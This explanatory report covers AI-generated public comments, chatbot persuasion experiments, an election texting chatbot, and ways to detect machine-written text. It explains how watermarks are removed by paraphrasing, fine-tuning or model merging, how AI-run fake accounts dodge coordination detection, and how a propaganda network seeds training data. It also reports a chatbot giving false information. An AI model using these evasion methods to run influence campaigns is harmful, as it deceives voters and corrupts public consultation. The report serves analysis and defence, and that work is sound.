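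In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, considered charging fees on gas heaters to encourage sales of electric ones. Its board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an item, but it received more than 20,000 emails opposing this one. The board rejected the proposal by seven votes to five.

The case became known through a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, which Government Technology also published as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Neither of the headline's claims, that AI generated the comments and that they swayed the decision, has been established. The emails came through CiviClick, a company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", but the article notes that it is unclear how the campaign used AI. Takemura's *Did fake comments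 sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that the company's chief executive later denied using AI in this campaign at all.

There is better evidence that some of the emails misrepresented their senders. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people. One thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency itself had written. When staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the emails. Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were sent without the supposed sender's knowledge, and people who knew nothing about the emails may have been more likely to reply.

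The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Insiders told the *Times* that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said in a sponsored article promoting his work that the platform "made the ultimate difference". But the board had also heard objections from almost 40 local governments, and a federal prosecutor had warned that he would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

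In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate this campaign and another one, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club had supported the rules. Takemura describes similar complaints elsewhere. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments submitted in their names through a different company. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the named constituents hadn't written them.

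Campaigns have long asked supporters to sign form letters, which is legitimate if the supporters agree. Officials can tell that these letters have a common origin because the wording is identical. A language model can word each supporter's letter differently, which removes that clue even when every sender is real and willing.

These cases do not show that fake comments have overwhelmed public consultation. *DOCKET* (2026) assembled 42.3 million comments on American federal rules. It found that commenters typically address specific provisions, and about a third of the time they contribute specialised knowledge. When agencies rewrote a provision, they adopted a commenter's wording in 11 to 26 percent of cases.

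*DOCKET* also suggests that public comments could become alike without any fraud. It asked language models how a proposed rule should change, and they mostly repeated claims that government and industry commenters had made. They rarely raised the points made by labor unions, advocates or individuals, and telling them to adopt a persona did not help. If thousands of people asked a chatbot to draft their comments, an agency could receive thousands of letters making the same arguments.

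### Influence operations and their reach

Covert political campaigns have usually struggled to reach the people they hoped to influence. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human labour, which AI can reduce, though cheaper writing does not by itself bring an account more readers. They add that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so it may have had effects that measures of opinion and turnout would miss.

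Whether AI has changed this is a question about evidence as late as October 2026. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, conclude that there is no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They sort operations into four levels:

1. People use models to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a network of fake personas, each with its own identity.
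3. Agents adjust their messages and targets to the response they get, with less human supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute tasks among themselves.

The documented cases belong near the bottom of this ladder. In one state-backed campaign, the operators published more articles after they adopted AI, and readers in a survey experiment found the articles no less credible. These findings don't show how many people read the articles. A report on Rwanda identified a pro-government network on X that used AI. Jaidka and Ahmed note that threat reports describe attempts to generate comments and fake personas with language models, including campaigns that failed to gain traction. But an AI company can observe only its own service, so its reports would miss an operator who runs a freely available model.

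Pro-Kremlin sites may influence what models learn in training as well as what they find in a search. One network, "Pravda", copies articles across hundreds of websites, and Schroeder and colleagues think it is aimed mainly at the software that collects text for language models. A model later trained on those sites may treat copies of the same article as separate sources.

A fake consensus online can also reach people who are offline. About 36 percent of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, and radio was the most widely used source of news. But those online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues warn that these people could mistake manufactured agreement for national opinion and repeat it on a talk show, where listeners could not see which accounts it came from.

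## From changed opinions to actions and election results

An opinion affects an election only if the person who holds it votes accordingly. Most of the persuasion experiments so far measured only what participants said they thought or would do. The donation experiment measured behavior, and a larger study has since tested whether chatbots can get people to take a small political action.

### Signing a petition

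In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments. They randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. Some participants then talked for an average of about seven minutes with a chatbot that tried to get them to sign. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

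Anyone willing to sign then had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation 8 pence more of a bonus payment, and they were 11.3 points more likely to stay with it when offered the chance to switch their donation to another charity. Persuasion had less effect on a tedious task in which people could click up to 100 times to raise more money. They made 2.3 more clicks, and the difference was not statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

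The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation style in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These correlations are across versions of the chatbot rather than across people, so a person's opinion may still affect what that person does. They are also imprecise, since with only eight strategies even a correlation of 0.6 could be due to chance.

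The results for individual prompts are more convincing because the researchers assigned them at random. In the first experiment, a prompt asking for information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, but it did not lead to more signatures than they did. In the second, it was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and a prompt that let the model combine all the strategies raised them by 23.7.

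This limits what a campaign can learn from the earlier finding that facts and evidence persuade best. Still, the worst strategy for gaining signatures was about two thirds as effective as the best. A campaign would therefore lose fewer signatures by choosing the wrong prompt than by failing to get people to talk with its chatbot.

Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, but the additional signatures came mainly from people who did. In an election, a chatbot's effect on turnout among a candidate's supporters would similarly be separate from its effect on undecided voters. American participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment became slightly more inclined to vote for the candidate they already supported, but this was a stated intention, not evidence that they voted.

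Signing a petition is also much easier than voting. Participants could sign within a minute of the conversation, on the device they were already using, while the researchers were paying them for their time. A voter may have to remember the conversation for three weeks and then find a polling place.

### From conversations to votes

The number of votes a campaign gains from a chatbot depends on four quantities:

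Votes gained = people contacted × share who converse × votes changed per conversation × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 2 percent of them have a conversation. If every 100 conversations produce 5 additional supporters, and half of that effect lasts until election day, the campaign gains 50 votes. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the total stays low if any one of them is very low, even if the others are high.

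Most persuasion experiments measure only the third quantity, and some also measure the fourth. They set the second close to 100 percent by paying people to take part. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to fill this gap with *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which follows the political scientist John Zaller in separating *receiving* a political message from *accepting* it. They measured acceptance in two survey experiments, then bought advertisements to measure the cost of getting a voter into a conversation.

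The first experiment, in December 2024, had 5,198 participants. Some talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for lower college tuition for immigrants without legal status. Others watched a three-minute video in which a teacher made the same case from personal experience, and a placebo group watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the video each raised support for the tuition policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. Whether the chatbot said it was an AI or claimed to be human made no detectable difference.

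The second experiment used a newer model, shorter videos and three issues. The 5,267 participants either talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a 30- to 60-second campaign advertisement, and a placebo group did neither. Again, the chatbot was no more persuasive than the video. Later models have done better. In the August 2025 comparison on the same tuition policy, chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a video.

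### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues first spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. This produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. They then offered people a dollar to take part, and also priced conversations on Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys. They assumed each conversation had the 5-point effect that remained after five weeks, so 100 conversations would gain 5 votes.

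For comparison, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip. People watch these less attentively than a video in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1 percent.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
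|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific users | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper than advertisements on these figures, but the comparison reduces the advertisement's effect by 99 percent without reducing the chatbot's. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people on Prolific seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot than people recruited through Meta.

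The result depends almost entirely on how much of their survey effect advertisements are assumed to keep. If they keep 14 percent, as the median expert thought, persuading one voter through YouTube advertisements costs about $7. Chatbots would then be several times more expensive, even if they kept their full effect. They are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2 percent. The price of advertising also matters. Chen and colleagues used the $50 per thousand views that campaign professionals reported from 2024, while Google's figures range from $2.70 to $8.10.

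The "persuaded voter" in these estimates is someone who came to support a tuition policy. Changing which candidate someone votes for is usually harder, so both methods would cost more per changed vote.

Campaigns would also have difficulty getting enough people to talk with a chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, and a campaign whose chatbot talked with all of them would gain about 5,500 votes nationwide. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering a dollar, and 73 of them (0.9 percent) wrote at least two messages. Chen and colleagues estimate that a campaign would gain 57,000 votes if the same share of 130 million adults did so. They conclude that chatbots were not yet a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but that this could change as the models improve and more people use them.

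### The Wisconsin Supreme Court election

In April 2026, Wisconsin elected Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, to a ten-year term on its Supreme Court. Before the vote, the group Defend Our Courts used a texting chatbot to support her. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million people it had identified as undecided, and that over 10,000 had responded. KSL gives similar figures, with more than 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks.

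The chatbot came from a company called Convos. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the company encourages clients to disclose in the opening text that the message comes from an AI. One founder said some people seem more willing to reply when they know this, though he called the evidence anecdotal.

About 0.9 percent of the people texted in Wisconsin responded, the same rate as for Meta users offered a dollar. Another vendor, Vector Political, told Javaid that 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1 percent. The company also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. The two rates may differ because the company left the shortest exchanges out of its count of conversations, or because it texted some people more than once.

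The number of votes gained per conversation is unknown, so three additional votes per 100 conversations is an assumption. That is more than Lin and colleagues' results imply for the American presidential race, where half the gap between the opposing chatbots was between 1 and 2 points, and less than the 4 to 5 points they imply for Canada. How much of the effect lasted until election day is also unknown. Lin and colleagues estimated that a third remained after more than a month, and the Wisconsin conversations took place closer to the vote than that.

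| Votes changed per 100 conversations (assumed) | Share that lasts (assumed) | Votes gained from 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | One third | 100 |
| 3 | All | 300 |
| 10 | One third | 333 |
| 10 | All | 1,000 |

These estimates treat the people who replied like participants in an experiment. Some may have written back only to complain, and others may already have supported Taylor. But Defend Our Courts' cofounder said that most residents still did not know whom to support less than two months before the election. That could have made them easier to persuade than voters in a presidential race.

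All of these totals are far smaller than the winning margin. According to America Votes, a coalition of progressive groups, Taylor won by 20 points, which is 200,000 votes for every million cast. Even if all 1,000 voters in the highest estimate had switched from Taylor's opponent, the margin would have changed by only 2,000 votes, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and adds one to the other.

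The chatbot was also only one part of the campaign. The coalition says its 18 member organisations in Wisconsin knocked on more than 90,000 doors and made over 220,000 phone calls, while partners sent more than a million texts and 1.1 million pieces of mail. Taylor's victory is not evidence of how well any one of these methods worked.

The cost per vote would depend mainly on the price of sending a text. Each additional cent per text would add $11,000 to the cost of reaching 1.1 million people. At a hypothetical three cents per text, the texts alone would cost $110 per vote if the campaign gained 300 votes, and $330 if it gained 100.

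### Whether attention limits the effect

The Wisconsin figures support an argument that sceptics made before campaigns had such tools. In *Misinformation reloaded* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that false content was already plentiful and cheap, yet most people saw very little of it. A small, very active minority consumed most of it because they wanted it. Generating more would therefore have little effect, since people have limited attention and reaching them costs far more than writing the message.

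*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* makes a more general version of this argument. Widely seen content can reach tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a highly persuasive message is rarely tens of times more persuasive than an average one. A message's total effect therefore usually depends more on how many people see it than on how persuasive it is.

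If a better model changed 6 votes per 100 conversations instead of 3, the Wisconsin campaign would gain 300 more votes. If the response rate instead rose from 0.9 percent to the 5 percent that Vector Political reports as the low end, the campaign would gain about 1,350 more votes with the same chatbot. That gain might be smaller in practice, because the extra people would probably be less interested than those who already reply.

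Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, cite evidence from real campaigns. Kalla and Broockman's analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising found an average effect of zero on candidate choice in American general elections. Nine further experiments on personal contact also averaged zero. In another study, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at 2 million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they detected no effect on turnout or on opinions of the candidates.

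Simon and Altay conclude that predictions of a large AI effect on the 2024 elections did not come true, and that long-standing influences such as party loyalty mattered far more. Their evidence on advertising and conventional campaign contact is strong, but it is less informative about current chatbots because the paper appeared in July 2025, before campaigns widely used texting agents. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier had set aside the idea of chatbots messaging people at scale as entirely speculative. Campaigns now do a version of this, although the vendors say they favour disclosing that the sender is an AI.

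*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about more recent technology. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale. It identifies larger risks in cheap production and monitoring by groups with few resources, and in governments building their preferred narratives into the models.

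### Close races and obscure ballots

People who worry more about chatbots can accept most of this and reply that elections are sometimes very close. Fortune (2025) reports that Trump won Sauk County in Wisconsin by 626 votes in 2024, after Joe Biden won it by 615 in 2020. These margins are from one county in a statewide race, but they show how evenly divided a place can be.

A small margin does not help a campaign much if the electorate is small too. At Wisconsin's response rate and 3 votes per 100 conversations, a campaign gains about 3 votes for every 10,000 people it texts. To overcome a deficit of 626 votes, it would have to text well over a million people, many times the population of Sauk County. In a statewide race with a million voters, texting all of them would gain about 270 votes. Even if those 270 people all switched sides, the margin would change by only about 540 votes, which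 could decide only an exceptionally close contest.

The estimate would be higher for an obscure ballot measure or a local race. Lin and colleagues found large effects on opinions about the Massachusetts psychedelics measure, which suggests that opinions move further when voters have heard little about the question. Voters with no firm preference also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. If 5 percent of people responded and 15 of every 100 conversations changed a vote, texting 10,000 voters would gain 75 votes, which can be enough to decide a school board or town council race. Both rates are hypothetical, and people may ignore texts about an election they care little about.

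Repeated use could also strengthen the effect. Chen and colleagues studied single conversations but expect chatbots to become more persuasive as people come to trust them and grow attached. A campaign's texting agent is unlikely to build that kind of relationship in three weeks, but an assistant someone uses every day might. Chen and colleagues also note that sustaining long-term use would cost more.

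Cheaper models may do little to lower the cost of persuading voters. In the Meta test, nearly all of the money went on getting people's attention, and running the model cost about 5 cents of the $3.68 spent on each conversation. If the model had been free, the cost per persuaded voter would have fallen only from about $74 to $73.

Cheap models matter more where a campaign would otherwise need people to talk to voters. CBS News describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in heavily Republican West Virginia, who calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but used it to text voters. AI agents can hold thousands of conversations in a day, far more than a small campaign's volunteers could. That may help a candidate with little money compete, even if each conversation is no more persuasive.

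But many campaigns may be using the same method. By July 2026, Convos was working with about 50 campaigns and hoped to reach 100 that year. If both sides in a race use chatbots, their effects will partly cancel. Voters may also reply less as the novelty wears off. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them.

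### Ordinary chatbots already have an audience

The attention problem is much smaller for general assistants, because people choose to consult them. In a Pew survey, 8 percent of American adults said they had used one for information about the 2026 election. That is about 21 million people, roughly 2,000 times as many as responded to the Wisconsin texts.

With an audience that large, even a tiny average effect could change many votes. If ordinary chatbots produced one extra vote for one party per 1,000 users, that party would gain about 21,000 votes nationwide. But this rate is hypothetical, and the votes would be spread over hundreds of races. Chatbots could also favour different candidates in different places, or push different users in opposite directions.

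The questions people ask chatbots may further limit the effect. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of real conversations with Grok and ChatGPT. He found that 5 to 18 percent of queries were political. People asked for facts, such as the date of an election, far more often than for judgments, such as whom to vote for. An accurate date may help someone vote, but it doesn't change which candidate they prefer.

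Sceptics of mass persuasion have a strong case against the claim that chatbots that text voters decide elections, because so few people reply. Low exposure is a much weaker objection when applied to ordinary chatbots. The uncertainty there is about how much the chatbot affects each user, and experiments with deliberately slanted chatbots show only that this effect could be greater than zero.

### Measuring an effect in a real election

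Two weeks after the November 2026 midterms, Bode and Groome wrote that fundamental questions remained about AI's reliability and effectiveness in elections. Researchers can't answer those questions from the results alone, because candidates who hire a chatbot company may also have more money or better organisers, and a vendor can always cite the clients who won.

A campaign could instead text a random half of its list and compare how the two halves voted. But a simple experiment would need more than 40 million people in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the expected difference of 3 votes per 10,000 people texted. Wisconsin has about 6 million residents, so a trial there that found no effect would be weak evidence that the conversations had changed no votes.

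Randomising people only after they reply would be much more efficient. Half would talk with the persuasive chatbot, and the rest would get neutral help, such as directions to a polling place. If the conversations changed 3 votes per 100, about 4,400 people in each group would be enough, provided the researchers could find out how all of them voted. More than 10,000 people responded to the Wisconsin campaign, so a trial of that size would have been possible.

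Because ballots are secret, the researchers would have to ask participants how they voted, and many would not answer. Turnout is easier to measure because American states keep records of who voted, so a trial like this could test whether a chatbot that gets supporters to sign a petition can also get them to vote.

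## Detecting machine-written persuasion and false claims

The headline about the 20,000 emails to Southern California's air-quality board called them AI-generated. Even if that was right, the board needed to know more. A resident who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a sincere letter sends a machine-written email, while a lobbyist who types a lie by hand sends a false one without a machine's help. Anyone trying to protect a vote or a public consultation faces four separate questions:

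- Did a machine write the text?
- Is it false?
- Is it part of a coordinated campaign?
- Does knowing any of this change its effect on people?

A tool that answers one of these well may be no help with the others.

### What readers notice

In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024), Williams, Chan and colleagues showed 2,340 people in Britain some material for an invented disinformation campaign, such as posts about a politician misusing campaign funds or a changed election date. Humans had written half of it, and one of 13 language models had written the other half. Nine of the 13 models passed as human more than half the time, and two passed more often than the human writers did. The newest model tested, Llama 3, came out in April 2024, and current models write far better.

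Ordinary readers have done little better than guess in most other studies too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. It also cites earlier research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55 percent. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such research, includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 percent of machine-written academic texts and 64 percent of human-written ones.

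In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked people to rate news items on two scales, one for whether a human or a machine wrote the item and one for whether it was legitimate or fake. Many earlier experiments had asked only "real or fake?", which treats an accurate machine-written summary as misinformation. Participants gave human and machine items similar authorship ratings, but about 98 percent of the items were machine-written, which left few human ones for comparison. The reported totals also conflict. The paper gives 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people but also at least five judgments per person, which would make more than 5,000.

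Experienced users of language models are much better at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people who often wrote with these models to judge 300 articles. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong about only one article, even though some of the machine-written ones had been paraphrased to disguise them. People therefore seem able to learn to recognise machine prose by using the models. But a voter glancing at a two-line comment has much less to go on than five attentive readers with a full article, and no agency could have five people read each of 20,000 emails.

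### Software that recognises machine prose

A trained detector learns from texts already labeled as human-written or machine-written. It gives each new text a score and flags those above a chosen threshold. Researchers judge it by the share of machine-written texts it catches and by its *false-positive rate*, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags.

On long texts, detectors now catch nearly all machine writing and almost never flag human writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents averaging about 750 words. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, caught 97 percent of the fully machine-written texts, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general model given only a prompt. Of 9,687 English texts by humans, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One member of the team works for Pangram's maker,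 but the finding that general models match its product hardly favours the company. In 2024, GPT-4o was right about who wrote the prose only 55 percent of the time on a smaller sample, but detection has since improved enough that older claims that it is hopeless are out of date.

Detection is less accurate on recent text. General models flagged as AI-written between 0.5 and 5 percent of recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human, although some of those articles may have come from newer models. Texts that a person drafted and a model then polished are also harder to detect. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, identified the prose as AI-written in 81 percent of them.

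Part of that difficulty is deciding what counts as machine-written. In one set of lightly edited texts, a model had typically changed 2 percent of the words, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such texts qualify. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) counts text that Pangram labels "mixed" as AI content, so its figures include passages that people partly wrote. This choice also affects false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran detectors, including GPTZero, on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted less confident ones.

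Social media posts are harder to classify because they are short. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had models imitate thousands of real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages. They then measured how often a detector gave a machine's message a higher score than a human's, with 50 percent expected from guessing. Existing detectors scored 60 to 70 percent. A detector trained on the imitations reached 97 percent, but only about 72 percent on posts by real automated accounts on Twitter. Messages were harder to detect when they came from larger models or from models that had seen examples of how the user replied in similar discussions.

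Judging whole accounts worked much better. With 20 posts from each account, one of the new detectors reached about 97 percent on the same Twitter data. That figure is probably too high for today's covert accounts, because researchers found the Twitter accounts through messages that exposed them, and those accounts used old models.

The same ability can threaten people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could name the account behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments from the text alone, without searching the web. A government could use a model like this to look for its critics as well as foreign propagandists.

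### How a watermark works

A detector has to infer a text's origin from its style. A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that the model's operator builds into its word choices so that software can recognise the text later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a method based on a "green list". Models actually choose *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, but it is simpler to think of words:

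1. Before the model chooses a word, the software turns the previous word into a random-looking number, using a formula that the operator can keep secret.
2. That number splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of all words, and a red list with the rest.
3. The software adds a small bonus to the score of every green word. When several words would fit, the model now picks a green one more often.
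4. To test a text later, anyone with the formula recreates the list at each position and counts the green words.

A human writer who knows nothing of the lists will use green words about as often as chance predicts. If G of a text's T words are green, the test calculates:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation. If the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary (γ = 0.25), a 200-word text would contain about 50 green words by chance, with fluctuations of about 6.1. A text of that length with 80 green words therefore has z = 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z is above 4, which should happen for only about three in 100,000 human texts.

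The test works better on longer texts. If a 40-word comment has the same proportion of green words, 16 of them, z is only 2.2. At that proportion, a text needs about 134 words for z to reach 4. The United Nations University notes that the EU's code of practice exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, an exemption that would cover most posts and many public comments.

Watermarks are also weaker when the wording is predictable. After "Barack", nearly every writer continues with "Obama", whether or not the watermark favors that word. A chatbot quoting a law or listing polling places has few choices of wording, so its text can carry little of the watermark's pattern.

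Paraphrasing removes green words, and each replacement also affects the word after it. If someone replaces every fourth word of the 200-word text, the 50 new words are green only by chance. So are the 50 words that follow them, because each list depends on the word before. That leaves about 65 green words in total and a z of 2.4, well below the threshold. OpenAI's watermark may work differently, but it is similarly fragile. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that the company's detector catches about 80 percent of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, but only 17 percent once a quarter of the words have changed.

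A longer text can make up for the lost signal. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), the same team asked volunteers to rewrite watermarked passages to remove the watermark. Enough fragments of the original survived that the watermark could be detected after about 800 tokens on average, with a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Watermarks are therefore better suited to detecting long texts, such as articles on a fake news site, than short messages from someone posing as a neighbour.

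Anyone can download an *open-weight model* and control how it picks words, so they can leave out the green-list step that a company can add on its own servers. *OpenMarkX* (2025) explains that developers must instead train the pattern into the model. Users can then weaken it by training the model further. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), ordinary further training cut detection of one such watermark to between 17 and 19 percent, while detection of a newer design remained at 60 to 66 percent. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found that blending a marked model with others is also highly effective at removing the mark, and they developed a training method that makes it more durable. None of these methods help against an operator who chooses a model that never had a watermark.

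Large companies now watermark text from their models. Google DeepMind described a production-ready watermark, SynthID-Text, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024). Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for nearly all Claude models, wherever people use them. Only approved organisations, such as regulators, researchers and fact-checkers, can use the detector. A watermark shows that Claude may have processed a text, perhaps only to translate or proofread it. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Customers who build on OpenAI's models have to opt in, so messages from a campaign's texting agent built on those models would carry a watermark only if the agent's vendor had opted in.

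### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector with a low error rate can make mostly false accusations if machine-written text is rare. Suppose an agency receives a million comments and uses a detector that catches 95 percent of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the human ones.

| Machine-written comments | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
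| 50,000 (5%) | 47,500 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |

Both rows use the same detector. In the second, people wrote 995,000 of the comments themselves, and the detector wrongly flags 1 percent of these, about twice the number of machine-written comments it catches.

A lower false-positive rate largely solves the problem. If the detector wrongly flagged one human comment in 10,000, as Gemini did with long documents, 98 percent of its flags in the second row would be correct. If it flagged one in 200, as Gemini did with recent news, the figure would be 49 percent. An agency therefore needs to know the false-positive rate for its own kind of text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) measured false-positive rates by running detectors on web pages from before 2022, when any flag had to be a mistake. An agency could do the same with its old comments.

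The same study suggests requiring two detectors to agree. In the samples it checked with Pangram, the two detectors never flagged the same human-written page. They also tended to catch the same machine-written texts, so an agency that required both to agree would lose fewer correct flags than if their results were independent. But text that escapes one detector will often escape the other.

Estimating how many comments are machine-written is easier than identifying which ones are. In the second row, the detector flags 1.47 percent of all comments. It would flag 1 percent if humans had written them all, so the agency can calculate the true share of 0.5 percent without accusing anyone. But the estimate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 1.4 percent, the same number of flags would mean that only about 0.07 percent of comments were machine-written.

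Wrongly flagging text as machine-written matters most when somebody acts on the flag. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite research showing that people writing in a second language are especially likely to be wrongly flagged, so an agency that deleted flagged comments could silence immigrants. Deleting correctly flagged comments could also be unfair, because many may come from real people who wanted help with their wording.

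### Checking claims automatically

None of these methods can show whether a claim is true. In automated fact-checking, software usually picks out the statements that evidence could confirm or refute, searches for that evidence, and has a language model compare each statement with the evidence.

Models can check factual claims well when good evidence exists. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Recent propaganda and local rumours are harder to check because a search may find little except the false story.

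How often a checker's rejections are wrong also depends on the share of claims that are accurate. If 810 of 1,000 campaign claims are accurate, a checker that rejects 90 percent of the false claims and 10 percent of the accurate ones would reject 171 false claims and 81 accurate ones. Nearly a third of its rejections would be wrong.

Such mistakes can leave people worse informed than no fact-check at all. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested this in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024). Their model correctly identified 90 percent of false political headlines, but seeing its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when the model wrongly labeled them false, and believed false headlines more when it gave an unsure verdict. Newer models make fewer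 such errors, but errors with serious consequences still occur. The debunking chatbot that Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested told some people that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered.

Fact-checking only some claims can also mislead people. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* describes earlier research in which marking some false stories as false made people more inclined to believe and share the unmarked false ones. A system that checks famous national claims and skips local ones could make the local ones look more credible.

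### Signs of coordination

Coordination depends on who controls the accounts, and a single post rarely reveals that, so investigators compare many accounts. They look at timing, such as accounts that repeatedly post within seconds of each other, and at shared narratives, such as an odd claim or phrase that appears in many places at once. They also study account histories. Fifty ordinary-looking accounts look suspicious as a group if they all opened in the same week and mostly share each other's posts.

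These signals worked well against older operations. Williams and colleagues note that those operations often posted the same message from many accounts or swapped a few words by rule. Tools such as Botometer combined posting habits, account details and network connections into one score. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that such methods are ineffective against sophisticated accounts run by language models.

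An agent can evade each signal. It can wait a random time before posting, as the University of Zurich's covert accounts on Reddit did, and word every message differently. It can also spend months discussing football before it mentions a candidate. An adaptive agent could also track which of its accounts a platform removes and change the habits those accounts shared.

Accounts meant to look like a majority must eventually support the same thing, which limits their ability to evade detection. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, messages became more alike as the accounts coordinated more closely. Software can compare the meaning of posts as well as their wording. But similar opinions are weak evidence that one operator controls the accounts, because real supporters also repeat their party's arguments and post at the same time after a debate.

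Stronger evidence often comes from outside the text. Platforms can see whether accounts share devices, phone numbers or payment details, and better prose does not hide those links. Outside researchers usually can't see them, and Trokhymovych and colleagues add that platforms have made even ordinary account data harder to obtain. In the California case, staff contacted the supposed senders and learned that some knew nothing about the emails, without anyone establishing whether AI had written them.

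### Whether a label changes the effect

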